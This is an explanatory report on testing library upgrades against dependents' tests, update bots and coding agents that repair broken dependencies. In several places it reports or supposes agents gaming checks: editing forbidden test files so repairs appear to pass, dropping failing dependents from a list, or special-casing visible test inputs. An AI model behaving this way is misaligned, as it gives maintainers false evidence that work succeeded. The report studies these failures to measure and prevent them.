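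npm, Maven Central and PyPI require nothing similar. Maintainers can run such tests voluntarily, and some tools make this easier. With npm's *dont-break*, a maintainer lists dependents in a file and the tool runs their tests before a release. As with BreakBot's settings, however, an agent could edit that file, here to remove a dependent whose tests fail.

alexwlchan argues that a tool like Crater would be impossible for Python, because every project runs its tests in a different way. That seems too strong. Debian distributes software in many languages, including Python, and gets around the problem by having maintainers add tests in a common format. But someone has to write those tests, which is a lot of work for a registry as large as PyPI.

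### How many faults do the tests detect?

Hejderup and Gousios planted 1,122,420 small faults, one at a time, in the dependencies of 262 Java projects. A typical fault changed a comparison, for example from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". They ran each project's tests and, separately, their own tool Uppdatera, which searches a call graph for paths from the project to the changed code.

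| Average share of planted faults detected | Projects' tests | Uppdatera |
|---|---|---|
| Direct dependencies | 47% | 74% |
| Transitive dependencies | 35% | 64% |

The averages hide large differences between projects. A quarter of them caught at least 80% of the faults in their direct dependencies.

The 47% also overstates how well a project's tests protect it, because the researchers planted faults only in functions that the tests already ran. In a larger group of 521 projects, tests covered an average of 55% of calls to direct dependencies. If tests run 55% of the functions a project uses and catch 47% of the faults in those, they catch about 26% of all faults that could affect the project. This estimate may be a little low, since well-tested projects probably do better on both measures.

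Uppdatera found more faults than the tests did, partly because it only has to detect that a project can reach a changed function, while a test has to detect a wrong result. It missed faults mostly in code that programs generate or load while they run, which a call graph often leaves out.

Uppdatera also raises more false alarms than tests do. Hejderup and Gousios compared the two methods on 22 real updates, which they had first classified by hand. The tests caught one of the four unsafe updates, and Uppdatera caught all four. But Uppdatera also flagged 7 of the 15 safe updates, while the tests flagged one. In one of those seven, the maintainers of commons-lang3, a popular Java library, had only moved some checks into a new function.

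One of the three unsafe updates that only Uppdatera caught was to another version of commons-lang3, which changed how the library measures the similarity of two pieces of text. The change broke one project's logic, though all of the project's tests passed. A sample of 22 updates is too small to give precise rates, but the two methods clearly make different mistakes. A maintainer could use Uppdatera to find changed functions that dependents use but don't test, and run the dependents' tests for the rest.

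### Does it help to combine many dependents?

Tests that are weak individually can still be useful together, because each project uses a package in its own way. Mujahid, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Using Others' Tests to Identify Breaking Updates*, using ten npm releases that had caused trouble. They found these releases through commits in which a developer returned one package to an older version and changed nothing else. For each release, they ran other dependents' tests with the older version and then the newer one.

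| Release | Dependents whose tests passed with the older version | Of these, dependents whose tests failed with the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| ESLint 2.4.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Express 3.4.0 | 19 | 3 |
| Express 4.2.0 | 38 | 2 |
| Intl.js 1.2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| jQuery 2.2.0 | 42 | 0 |
| Marked 0.3.5 | 64 | 3 |
| Marked 0.3.9 | 28 | 2 |
| Nodemon 1.12.1 | 21 | 0 |
| Passport 0.3.0 | 13 | 1 |
| Request 2.83.0 | 83 | 2 |

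The method caught six of the ten. In each of those six cases, only one to three dependents failed, or 2.4% to 15.8% of those tested. A maintainer who had tried only five or ten dependents could easily have missed the failures.

The four misses had different causes. ESLint and Intl.js had too few usable dependents. The tests of jQuery's dependents didn't run any of jQuery's code. Nodemon 1.12.1 failed only on older JavaScript systems, and the researchers tested only on the latest version of Node.js. More dependents might have helped with ESLint and Intl.js, but not with Nodemon unless the researchers had also tested on an older system.

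Mujahid and colleagues didn't try the method on harmless releases, so they reported no false-alarm rate. This is a serious gap because they counted a single failing dependent as evidence of a break.

They also had trouble getting the tests to run. Of the 1,447 dependents they tried to build, 904 built and only 314 (22%) passed their tests with the older version. Builds most often failed because npm couldn't install the project's other dependencies. These were old copies of the projects, so current ones might do better.

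Sun, Rosà and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Assessing and Extending Code Coverage for NPM Packages*, had a similar success rate with lodash. Of the first 1,500 dependents they tried, 388 (26%) had tests that passed and used some of lodash's code. Together, those tests ran 55.4% of lodash's statements, while lodash's own tests ran 27.5%. Both sets together ran about 66%.

The figure for lodash's own tests is low partly because of how lodash is packaged. Lodash includes one main file and hundreds of small ones, and its maintainers test only the main file. Many dependents load the small files directly, so the dependents' tests cover code that people use and the maintainers' tests miss. The dependents' tests still might not catch a change in that code, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

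The same idea works in Java, but usable tests are scarce there too. Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025), in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, found that tests from one to five other dependents covered 35% to 100% more of a library than one project's tests alone. Among projects that could fix a vulnerability by upgrading a library, only about 15% could get five passing sets of tests from other dependents.

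### How many dependents are enough?

Suppose a new version affects 3% of a package's dependents, and an affected dependent's tests detect the fault 47% of the time. A randomly chosen dependent then reveals the fault with probability 0.03 × 0.47 = 0.0141, or 1.41%. If the maintainer tests 100 dependents, the probability that at least one reveals it is:

1 − (1 − 0.0141)^100 ≈ 76%

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The second column of figures below uses the 26% that allows for untested functions, and the third assumes a break that affects only 0.3% of dependents.

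| Dependents tested | 3% affected, 47% detect it | 3% affected, 26% detect it | 0.3% affected, 47% detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 76% | 54% | 13% |
| 300 | 99% | 90% | 35% |

Reverse-dependency testing is therefore good at finding common breaks but often misses rare ones. A rare break can still do a lot of harm. If a package has 100,000 dependents, a break that affects 0.3% of them affects 300 projects.

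These figures also include only usable dependents. At the success rates in the two npm studies, a maintainer would need to start with about 390 to 460 dependents to get 100 usable ones.

The formula assumes that the maintainer chooses dependents at random and that each affected dependent has the same, independent chance of detecting the fault. Independence is doubtful because detection depends on the kind of fault. Nearly every test that calls a function will fail if the function starts to crash, but if it starts to reject trailing spaces, perhaps no dependent has a test that includes one.

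In the most extreme case, every affected dependent's tests would detect the same 47% of faults and miss the other 53%. The average detection rate would be the same, but testing 100 dependents would find a fault only 45% of the time, and testing more could never raise this above 47%. The truth is probably between the two cases, so 76% is likely too high for the quiet changes in behaviour that local tests also miss.

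### Choosing better than at random

A maintainer who knows which code has changed can choose dependents that use it. Chen, Hassan and colleagues' *Taming Behavioral Backward Incompatibilities via Cross-Project Testing and Analysis* (2020) describes DeBBI, a tool that does this for Java with search-engine methods. The query is the names of the changed library classes, and each document lists the library classes that one dependent uses. DeBBI ranks the best matches first but moves a dependent down if a higher-ranked one uses the library in much the same way, since the two would probably reveal the same break. Within each dependent, it runs only the tests that could reach the changed classes.

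On Java's standard library, DeBBI cut the time to find the first break by 99.1%, and the average time to find each distinct break by 70.8%, compared with testing dependents in no particular order. The tool has found 97 compatibility bugs in all, and developers have confirmed that 19 of them were previously unknown.

A search like this raises the 3% in the formula. If 30% of the chosen dependents are affected and 47% of those detect the fault, testing 20 gives a 95% chance of finding it. A call graph could make the choice more precise by matching functions instead of classes. Neither method helps if the dependents' tests don't check the changed behaviour.

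Many studies and tools start with popular dependents, which are easier to find and more likely to have working tests. Sun and colleagues, for example, ranked dependents by downloads. But popular projects may also keep up with changes and avoid undocumented features. If a break affects 3% of all dependents but only 1% of popular ones, testing 100 popular dependents finds it 38% of the time, compared with 76% for 100 chosen at random from all dependents. The coffee-poll plugin that lodash broke would have been far down a list ranked by downloads.

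A sensible sample of dependents would include some popular projects, some chosen with DeBBI or a call graph, and some chosen at random. Popular projects belong in the sample because a break in one of them harms many people. If an agent can see the failing tests, the maintainer should also withhold a few dependents from it. Otherwise the agent could add special handling for the exact inputs in those tests, and similar inputs would still fail elsewhere.

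### Recording more than the tests check

A dependent's test may run the changed code and still pass because it doesn't check the part of the result that changed. Two research tools try to catch more breaks using such tests.

*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) presents Gilesi, a tool for Java. While a dependent's tests run, Gilesi records every call to the library with its inputs and result. It does the same with the library's new version and reports any difference, even if all the tests pass.

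One of their examples is commons-text, a library that can split text into a list of words. Version 1.9 returned an ordinary list, but version 1.10 returned a fixed-length list of the same words. A test that checks the words passes with both versions, but a program that adds a word to the list crashes with version 1.10. Gilesi would report the change because it also records the type of list.

Monce and colleagues tested Gilesi on two libraries and 27 of their dependents. They disabled 158 library methods one at a time, so that each returned only an empty or default value. Gilesi caught 96% of these faults and the dependents' own tests caught 89%. The dependents' tests did much better here than in Hejderup and Gousios's study, probably because a method that does nothing is easier to notice than one with a slightly wrong comparison. Monce and colleagues expect Gilesi's advantage to be larger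 for subtler faults, but they haven't tested this yet.

The researchers also haven't measured how often Gilesi reports harmless changes, and the rate could be high. If chardet's dependents had used a similar tool on version 7.0.0, it would have flagged the files that chardet began to identify correctly as well as those it began to get wrong. Results that vary from run to run, such as the current time, also cause problems, and the researchers had to discard any test whose recordings weren't stable.

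Mezzetti, Møller and Torp's *Type Regression Testing to Detect Breaking Changes in Node.js Libraries* (2018) takes a narrower approach for npm. Their tool uses dependents' tests to record the types of values a library accepts and returns, and reports when an update changes those types. It found 26 breaking changes in minor and patch updates of 12 popular libraries. Recording only types should produce fewer reports of harmless changes, but it would miss a change in date format from `03/04` to `04/03`, because both are text.

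### False alarms from unreliable tests

Some tests, called flaky tests, can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, for instance because they depend on a slow website or on the order in which two tasks finish. If a flaky test happens to pass with the old version and fail with the new one, the result looks the same as a break.

False alarms are common when a change is tested against many dependents. If each dependent's tests have a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the change, a run of 100 dependents has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Rerunning each failure once would cut this to about 1%, but only if the rerun is independent of the first run. A test that fails because a website is down, for example, will fail again a minute later.

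Debian's developers planned for this early on. Their planning notes, *autopkgtest gating migration*, include retrying tests a couple of times and letting people override a blockage. But retrying can hide a real fault that appears only occasionally. For example, the version of chardet that crashed on about 2% of two-byte inputs would usually have passed on a second try if the test had chosen its input at random.

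In Crater runs, most compiler failures are genuine but test failures are "mostly spurious", according to Rust Forge's *Triaging Crater Runs*. Reviewers use tools to group similar failures, then read the logs and partly guess which ones are real. Crater therefore detects code that no longer compiles more reliably than hidden changes in behaviour, which appear only among the test failures.

### Dependents that nobody else can test

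Maintainers can test only the dependents they can find and run. According to Crater's guide, a successful run doesn't rule out breakage, because companies keep much of their code private. Crater also runs only on Linux with one type of processor, so it can't detect a problem that occurs only on Windows.

For rsync, reverse-dependency testing would have helped very little, because maintainers can't find most of the scripts that use it and few of those scripts have tests. Tridgell could have collected typical scripts from users and turned them into tests, but those would have been rsync's own tests rather than its dependents' tests.

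chardet was a better candidate, since many of its dependents are public packages. Almost any test of a package that imported `chardet.universaldetector` would have failed at once. The new encoding names would probably have broken some tests too. The UTF-7 errors would have appeared only if a dependent's test files happened to contain text such as a Git hash.

Security fixes must be kept secret, so a maintainer can't test them publicly, but can download the dependents' tests, which are already public, and run them on a private computer. Debian's planning notes suggest that its security team could one day test all reverse dependencies this way before a release. The main obstacle is time, as a maintainer with 33 vulnerabilities to fix may not have several days for each round of tests.

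### Paying for the tests when agents make more changes

In Mujahid and colleagues' study, a dependent's tests took an average of 66 seconds when they passed, and 90% of dependents finished within 50 seconds. At 66 seconds each, testing a new version on 100 dependents takes just under two hours on one computer, or a few minutes if the work is split across many. The results for the old version can be reused.

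Tests for Java projects can take much longer. Among the 22 updates that Hejderup and Gousios examined, one project's tests ran for six and a half hours, while Uppdatera finished in under 14 minutes.

The computer time needed for these tests grows with the number of changes. If agents raise a project's output from 10 pull requests a month to 30, testing each one on 100 npm dependents takes 55 hours of computer time instead of 18. That is manageable for one package, but doing the same for a whole registry would take far more. Nose says Rust's ordinary checks already use more than three million minutes of computer time a month, and he expects the problem to keep growing.

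Testing each release instead of each pull request would avoid most of these test runs. The maintainers could combine the 30 pull requests and run the 100 dependents' tests once. If two dependents failed, they could bisect the history and rerun only those two dependents' tests, which would take about five more rounds. But an agent or reviewer would learn of a break days after the change, when other code might already rely on that change.

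Rust compromises by testing a few projects routinely and thousands only when a change seems risky or a release is near. This works for agents' pull requests if someone can identify the risky ones. An interface comparison or a call graph could help by flagging for wider testing any change that affects a function many dependents use.

Maintainers can also run fewer tests. Sun and colleagues' tool finds the fastest set that still covers the same code. This works well for measuring coverage, but it can miss breaks because two tests can run the same lines with different inputs. The tool might, for example, discard the only test whose input has a trailing space.

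### Pre-releases and invited testers

A maintainer can also ask dependents' developers to do the testing by publishing a pre-release, a trial version that comes out before the final one and is usually labeled "beta" or "rc" (release candidate). Companies can run their private tests against it without showing anyone their code. People who use the software on unusual systems, or in ways that no public test covers, can also try it.

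Rust does both. Its developers start a Crater run as soon as each beta version is out and compare the results with those from the current stable version. They group the regressions by cause and report them to the compiler team while there is still time to fix them.

A pre-release helps only if people try it, and many wait for the final version. Those who do try it tend to be enthusiasts with up-to-date systems, so they may miss a fault that affects a rarely updated server. A lack of problem reports is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that many people ran their tests successfully or that nobody ran any. Maintainers could ask testers to report successes as well as failures, along with the features they used.

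For a security release, maintainers can invite a private group of testers, as Tridgell did for rsync 3.5.0, but the group has to stay small because each extra tester makes a leak more likely. By the formula above, 20 testers would have a 46% chance of catching a break that harms 3% of users, even if every affected tester noticed it. Maintainers can improve those odds by inviting people who use the software in different ways, such as a backup provider, a Linux distributor and someone who runs it on an old system.

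## Can dependents protect or repair themselves?

After maintainers publish a breaking version, developers whose software depends on it can delay the upgrade or adapt their own code. Waiting gives the maintainers time to fix the problem before it reaches everyone, but it also delays security fixes. Coding agents have made adapting code easier, though in published tests even the best ones complete only about half to two-thirds of difficult upgrades.

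### Putting off an upgrade

A project can avoid receiving new releases automatically by pinning a dependency to one exact version or using a lockfile. It then keeps the old version until a developer or an update bot changes the recorded version number. A breaking release then arrives in a pull request, where the project's tests run and a developer can restore the old number.

In the invented example from earlier, 4,000 of a package's 10,000 dependents adopted a release in its first week, and 60 broke. If pins had limited early adopters to 1,000, about 15 would have broken. A fix within the week would have let the other projects skip the bad version.

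Many projects use a bot such as Dependabot or Renovate to upgrade their dependencies. The bot opens a pull request when a dependency has a new release. Both bots let a project set a waiting period, such as seven days, before they propose a new release.

Waiting before installing a new release protects a project only if the maintainers withdraw a bad release during the wait, or if someone reads the bug reports and skips it. Suppose a project had applied a seven-day wait to chardet and always taken the newest version that was old enough. It would have received version 7.0.0, which mistook text with Git hashes for UTF-7, on 9 March and the corrected 7.0.1 on 11 March. It would have had the fault for two days, as long as a project that installed each release immediately. Bug reports also depend on someone installing the release early, so if every dependent waited a week, the reports would start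 a week later.

Projects can exempt security fixes from the wait, but the rsync release that broke people's backups was a security release, so it would have been exempt.

These defences can also block harmless upgrades. *BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) collects 571 dependency updates that broke the builds of Java projects. Compilation errors and failed tests accounted for 76% of the failures. Some of the rest occurred because the new version violated a rule the project had set for its dependencies or conflicted with its locked versions.

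### What delay costs

Maven projects pin dependency versions by default, and many pins become outdated. Vikram and colleagues examined projects that directly used any of the 500 most popular Maven libraries in May 2023. They called a pin stale if a newer version with the same major number was already available when the project published its release. Of 244,819 projects, 61% had at least one stale pin, and the median stale pin was 370 days out of date.

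The researchers then compared known vulnerabilities in the old and new versions for 46,365 possible upgrades. Upgrading would have reduced the number of vulnerabilities in 9.9% of cases, increased it in 2.9%, and left it unchanged in 87.2%.

The comparison probably slightly overstates the case for upgrading, because people have had longer to find flaws in the older versions. Many of the vulnerabilities would also have been harmless to a particular project because, as Mir and colleagues found, few projects can reach the vulnerable code. But when a project can reach it, the flaw can do serious harm. In 2017, attackers stole data on more than 140 million consumers from the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a Java library, even though a fix had been available for over two months.

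Delay also makes the eventual upgrade harder. In the Maven figures cited earlier, updating to the latest version broke dependents more than twice as often as updating to the next one. A project that upgrades rarely avoids some short-lived faults, but it may need a large migration just when it urgently needs a security fix.

### Pooling other projects' test results

An update bot can reduce the risk by reporting how the same upgrade went for other projects. Dependabot does this with a compatibility score:

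compatibility score = projects whose checks passed after the upgrade ÷ projects that tried it

Dependabot's compatibility score counts only upgrades between the same two versions, in projects whose checks passed before the upgrade. Dependabot displays the score once at least five projects have tried the upgrade.

*Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan, 2024) collected 618,045 of these records and found that 83% had fewer than five results, so Dependabot displayed no score. The true share of upgrades without a score is higher, because upgrades that no project had tested don't appear in the records. Scores are missing partly because only 38% of the Dependabot pull requests studied, from 2017 to 2021, had any automatic checks, and partly because the results for one new release are split among all the old versions people upgrade from.

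Pooling similar upgrades would raise the share with at least five results from 17% to 39% if the bot combined starting versions that differ only in their patch number, and to 68% if it combined all those with the same major number. The combined score would be less specific, however, since an upgrade from 2.1 may break something that an upgrade from 2.8 doesn't.

Even when Dependabot shows a score, the score is hard to interpret. Of the displayed scores, 76% were above 90%, and half had a margin of error of more than 15 percentage points. If an upgrade made 20% of projects fail their checks, the first five projects would still have a 33% chance of all passing, which would give the upgrade a perfect score.

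More results wouldn't fully solve this problem for hidden breaks. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that an upgrade harms 3% of projects and 47% of those have a test that detects it. After thousands of attempts, the score would settle at about 98.6%, which looks excellent. Failures unrelated to the upgrade would hide even that small drop. Some projects in the study ran only checks unrelated to compatibility, such as adding a label to the pull request, and about 6% of those runs failed.

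Vikram and colleagues' tool, Pin-Freshener, avoids part of this problem. It uses reverse-dependency testing and gives an upgrade a score of zero if even one project's tests break. They tried it on 4,576 upgrades that would have reduced vulnerabilities. Other projects' tests were available for 1,308 of them, and 458 of those (35%) broke at least one project even though none of the upgrades changed the major version, so developers often have good reason to hesitate before installing a security fix.

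Developers seem to rely more on their own experience than on the score. Rombaut and colleagues tried to predict which Dependabot pull requests developers would merge. Given one merged and one unmerged pull request, a model that used only the score ranked the merged one higher 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also used pooled scores and the project's own upgrade history did so 78% of the time. But developers also merged 28% of the pull requests whose checks had failed, so this doesn't show that the second model predicts breakage better.

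### Do agents make breakage cheap?

If an agent can repair a dependent for a few cents, breaking changes may matter much less than they used to. Maintainers could clean up their interfaces freely, and agents would update each dependent's code to work with the new version. This depends on how often the repairs work.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, tested this with a benchmark called DepBench. They started with 4,660 pull requests in which a bot had proposed an upgrade and a person had then changed other files to make it work. They divided each pull request into the upgrade, the developer's repair and the developer's changes to the tests. They kept 203 upgrades that gave the right result in all four of these states:

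| Dependency | Developer's repair | Developer's test changes | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | No | Pass |
| New | No | Yes | Fail |
| New | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Old | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The first state shows that the project worked before the upgrade. The middle two show that the upgraded project needs the repair. The last excludes pull requests, such as unrelated bug fixes, in which the repair and tests would have worked without the upgrade.

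An agent received the old project and an instruction to upgrade one dependency. It had an hour to change the version and repair the code, without seeing the developer's repair or test changes. The best of ten set-ups, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%). The same model completed 99 in Codex but only 70 in Claude Code, so the software around the model mattered too. No set-up completed 65 of the upgrades. (Another benchmark called DepBench, with 95 cases, leaves out behavioural breaks.)

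The most common problem was an incomplete migration, which occurred in 36.5% of the 1,262 failed runs. In one task, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab had changed its identifiers from ordinary integers to 64-bit integers. Two agents updated the code that called the library but left in place a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type. In 31.5% of the failed runs, the repaired code ran but behaved wrongly, and in 28.6% the agent had misdiagnosed the problem. A run could have several labels. The percentages are approximate because language models assigned the labels, with only moderate agreement between them.

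Some of the failures are debatable. ArcadeDB, a database, upgraded a query library that now raised an error when a calculation exceeded the largest allowed integer. Two agents added code to keep the old result. Both repairs failed because the developer's revised test expected the new error. But the agents' repairs would have protected programs that used ArcadeDB and relied on the old result, while the developer's change would have broken them. In 142 of the 203 tasks, the developer had changed existing tests or their data to match the new behaviour, so the benchmark may have rejected other repairs that would have been safer for projects further downstream.

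After studying the failures, Luo and colleagues wrote short instructions for agents. An agent should read the migration guide for the exact version, search the whole project for uses of the old interface, and search again after its edits. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 completed 115 of the 203 upgrades in Copilot CLI, up from 100, and 105 in Codex, up from 99. The gain might be smaller on new upgrades, because the researchers based the instructions on failures from the same set.

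These results apply to difficult upgrades, because the researchers excluded those that needed only a new version number. They also excluded upgrades that developers had abandoned, which may be even harder. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published repair results for them on this benchmark. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol only to judge the failed runs.

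### Finding the call that changed

A behavioural break is harder to repair because the library may not appear in the error message. Chen and colleagues, who documented lodash's effect on the coffee-poll plugin, first asked agents to repair 100 such breaks without extra help. They used two inexpensive 2025 models, qwen3-coder and GLM-4.5-Air, because one release can break many projects and each needs its own repair.

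In 61% of qwen3-coder's runs and 83% of GLM-4.5-Air's, the agent read neither the upgraded library's documentation nor its code. In about two-thirds of the failed runs, the agent never identified the library function whose behaviour had changed.

The two versions of a library typically differed by about 116,000 lines, so the researchers built a tool called BBCFixer to find the relevant ones:

1. It runs the failing test with the old version of the library and then with the new one, and records every call to the library along with its result.
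2. It looks for calls whose results differ. It ranks calls from the project's own code above calls from other libraries, and favours files that appear in the error message. If several calls remain, it chooses the earliest.
3. It searches the differences between the two versions for lines that mention the chosen function or terms from the error message.
4. It gives the agent the old and new results, along with the relevant lines.

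For example, `format_date` might return `2026-08-11` with the old version and `11/08/2026` with the new one. A later function that prints the date would also give a different result, but only because it received a different date. The earliest call whose result differs therefore points to the cause.

| Result over three attempts at 100 repairs | qwen3-coder alone | With BBCFixer | GLM-4.5-Air alone | With BBCFixer |
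|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share repaired | 49.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Breaks repaired in all three attempts | 33 | 42 | 42 | 56 |
| Cost per successful repair, including failed attempts | 9.8 cents | 9.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 5.4 cents |

The tool made repairs more reliable without raising their cost. A method that had agents search changelogs and release notes did worse, repairing 38.0% of the breaks with qwen3-coder and 61.7% with GLM-4.5-Air, and it cost more per repair with both. About half of the failed qwen3-coder runs that the researchers examined had used most of their budget on the search.

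It's less clear that identifying the right function explains BBCFixer's gains. Its evidence pointed to the right function in only 51 of the 100 cases. In those, the repair rate rose by about 10 percentage points with each model. In the other 49, it still rose by about 5 or 6 points, according to a calculation from the published averages. The wrong call may have contained useful clues, or the instructions that came with the evidence may have helped on their own. Chen and colleagues didn't test the instructions without the evidence.

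They also didn't test the best current models, which may investigate upgrades more carefully. The repair rates aren't directly comparable with DepBench's, because the agents here started with a failing test and an error message.

At these prices, trying to repair all 60 broken projects in the invented example would cost a few dollars in model fees. At GLM-4.5-Air's rate of 67.3%, about 40 of the repairs would pass the projects' tests. Developers would still have to review those 40 repairs and deal with the other 20 projects. If the package's maintainers restored the old behaviour instead, that one change would fix all 60 projects.

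### Repairing abandoned packages

Some packages have no maintainers left to review a repair. requests-html, a Python package for reading web pages, has had no release since 2019 but still gets more than a million downloads a month. Such packages can stop working when Python or one of their dependencies changes.

*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could get old projects working again. It used 193 Python and 122 Java projects whose tests passed in their original environment but failed in a modern one. Of the Python projects, 47 were unmaintained. The other 146 were old copies of active projects, taken just before their maintainers fixed a compatibility problem.

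The agents were told not to edit the tests, but they often did. Four models in Claude Code appeared to repair 37% to 51% of the Python projects, but only 20% to 24% still passed once the edits to test files were removed. The repair rate for GPT-5.2 in Codex fell only from 51.8% to 49.7%. Pyupgrade, a tool that rewrites outdated Python code by fixed rules, repaired 14.5%.

About 90% of the forbidden edits were plausible updates, such as replacing an outdated testing tool, rather than attempts to cheat. When the researchers blocked such edits from the start, one of the models, Kimi K2.5, repaired 41.5% of the projects, compared with 22.8% when they removed them afterwards. Blocking the edits in advance therefore led to better repairs and gave a better idea of what the agent could do.

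Lin and colleagues then examined 34 unmaintained Python packages whose original tests passed after an agent's repair. In five cases, the agent hadn't made a relevant repair or the package hadn't needed one. Seven others failed in realistic use. The other 22 worked, but five of them had new faults caused by the repair and five had faults from other causes. The researchers found no faults in the remaining 12.

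One of the packages was PyCG, the call-graph tool for Python. Repairing it meant fixing two faults, and PyCG's 29 tests missed the second, which appeared only when another program used PyCG in a certain way. Scalpel, a code-analysis library that depends on PyCG, then needed a two-line change.

A repaired package is also a new upstream version for its own dependents. The new faults in the five packages included code that hid errors and a function that silently damaged its output. The packages' own tests missed the faults in all five, so repairing one break can cause another further downstream.

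These agents are also old now. Newer ones may repair more packages, but better repairs won't make a package's original tests more thorough.

### Breaks that no test reveals

BBCFixer starts with a failing test, and most other repair tools need either that or a build error. If a dependent has neither, nobody knows that there is anything to repair. The number of breaks that agents fix is therefore:

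repaired projects = broken projects × share with a detected failure × share of those repaired

In the invented example, better detection would help more than better repair. Only 20 of the 60 broken projects had a test that revealed the problem. If agents repair 60% of those, 12 projects recover and 48 stay broken. If agents repaired all 20, 40 projects would still be broken. If every project detected the failure and agents still repaired only 60%, 24 would stay broken.

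Before upgrading a dependency, an agent could look for silent changes by running the program on real inputs with the old and new versions and comparing the results, much as Gilesi does with calls to a library. But it would have to decide which differences matter, without a failing test to guide it. It could also miss differences that appear only in production, with real users, large amounts of data and connections to other systems.

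Spotify had such a failure in 2026. Its engineers run nearly 3,000 services and have long used automated tools to make the same change across many of them. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), these tools had produced about half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. Complicated changes were hard to script, so the engineers began using coding agents for them. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged each month has since more than doubled.

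In September 2026, Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, wrote in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that an automated dependency upgrade had passed the company's checks but failed in production and affected users. The case shows that a company with extensive testing can still miss a harmful upgrade. Singer doesn't name the dependency or say whether a coding agent made the upgrade, so the case isn't evidence that agents cause more breakage.

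Spotify merges most of its automated changes without human approval once they pass the checks. In response to the failure, it is strengthening those checks and expanding its ability to roll back changes. It also now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns each service. Rollbacks and scheduling won't prevent a bad upgrade, but they can shorten the time users are affected. A team can roll back a change before anyone understands the fault, but this may not undo all the harm if the new version has already saved wrong data. It also brings back any vulnerability that the upgrade had fixed.

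### When agents choose the dependencies

Agents also decide which packages a project uses, and their choices affect how hard later upgrades are. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in the AIDev pull requests. Of the agents' changes, 45% added a dependency, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version.

| Dependencies added or updated | Agents | People |
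|---|---|---|
| Total | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Version had a known vulnerability at the time | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions that needed a major upgrade to reach a fix | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |

The last row matters most for compatibility because major upgrades are the most likely to require changes to a project's code. In about 0.9% of their choices, agents left a project with a vulnerable version that only a major upgrade could fix, compared with 0.2% for people. The developers of such a project must either keep the vulnerability or attempt an upgrade that may be as difficult as those in DepBench.

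The gap may have causes other than the agents' judgement. Singla and colleagues didn't match the tasks done by agents and humans, and agents may have worked more often on projects that already used old versions. The human pull requests also averaged about ten dependency changes, compared with fewer than two for agents, so a few large pull requests by humans could have affected the results.

Agents may choose vulnerable versions because those versions appear in their training data, which can be years out of date. A safer version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. An agent could find it by looking up current releases and known vulnerabilities before editing the list of dependencies. The newest version isn't always the best choice because it may have unreported faults, but a recent version that still receives fixes usually makes later upgrades smaller.
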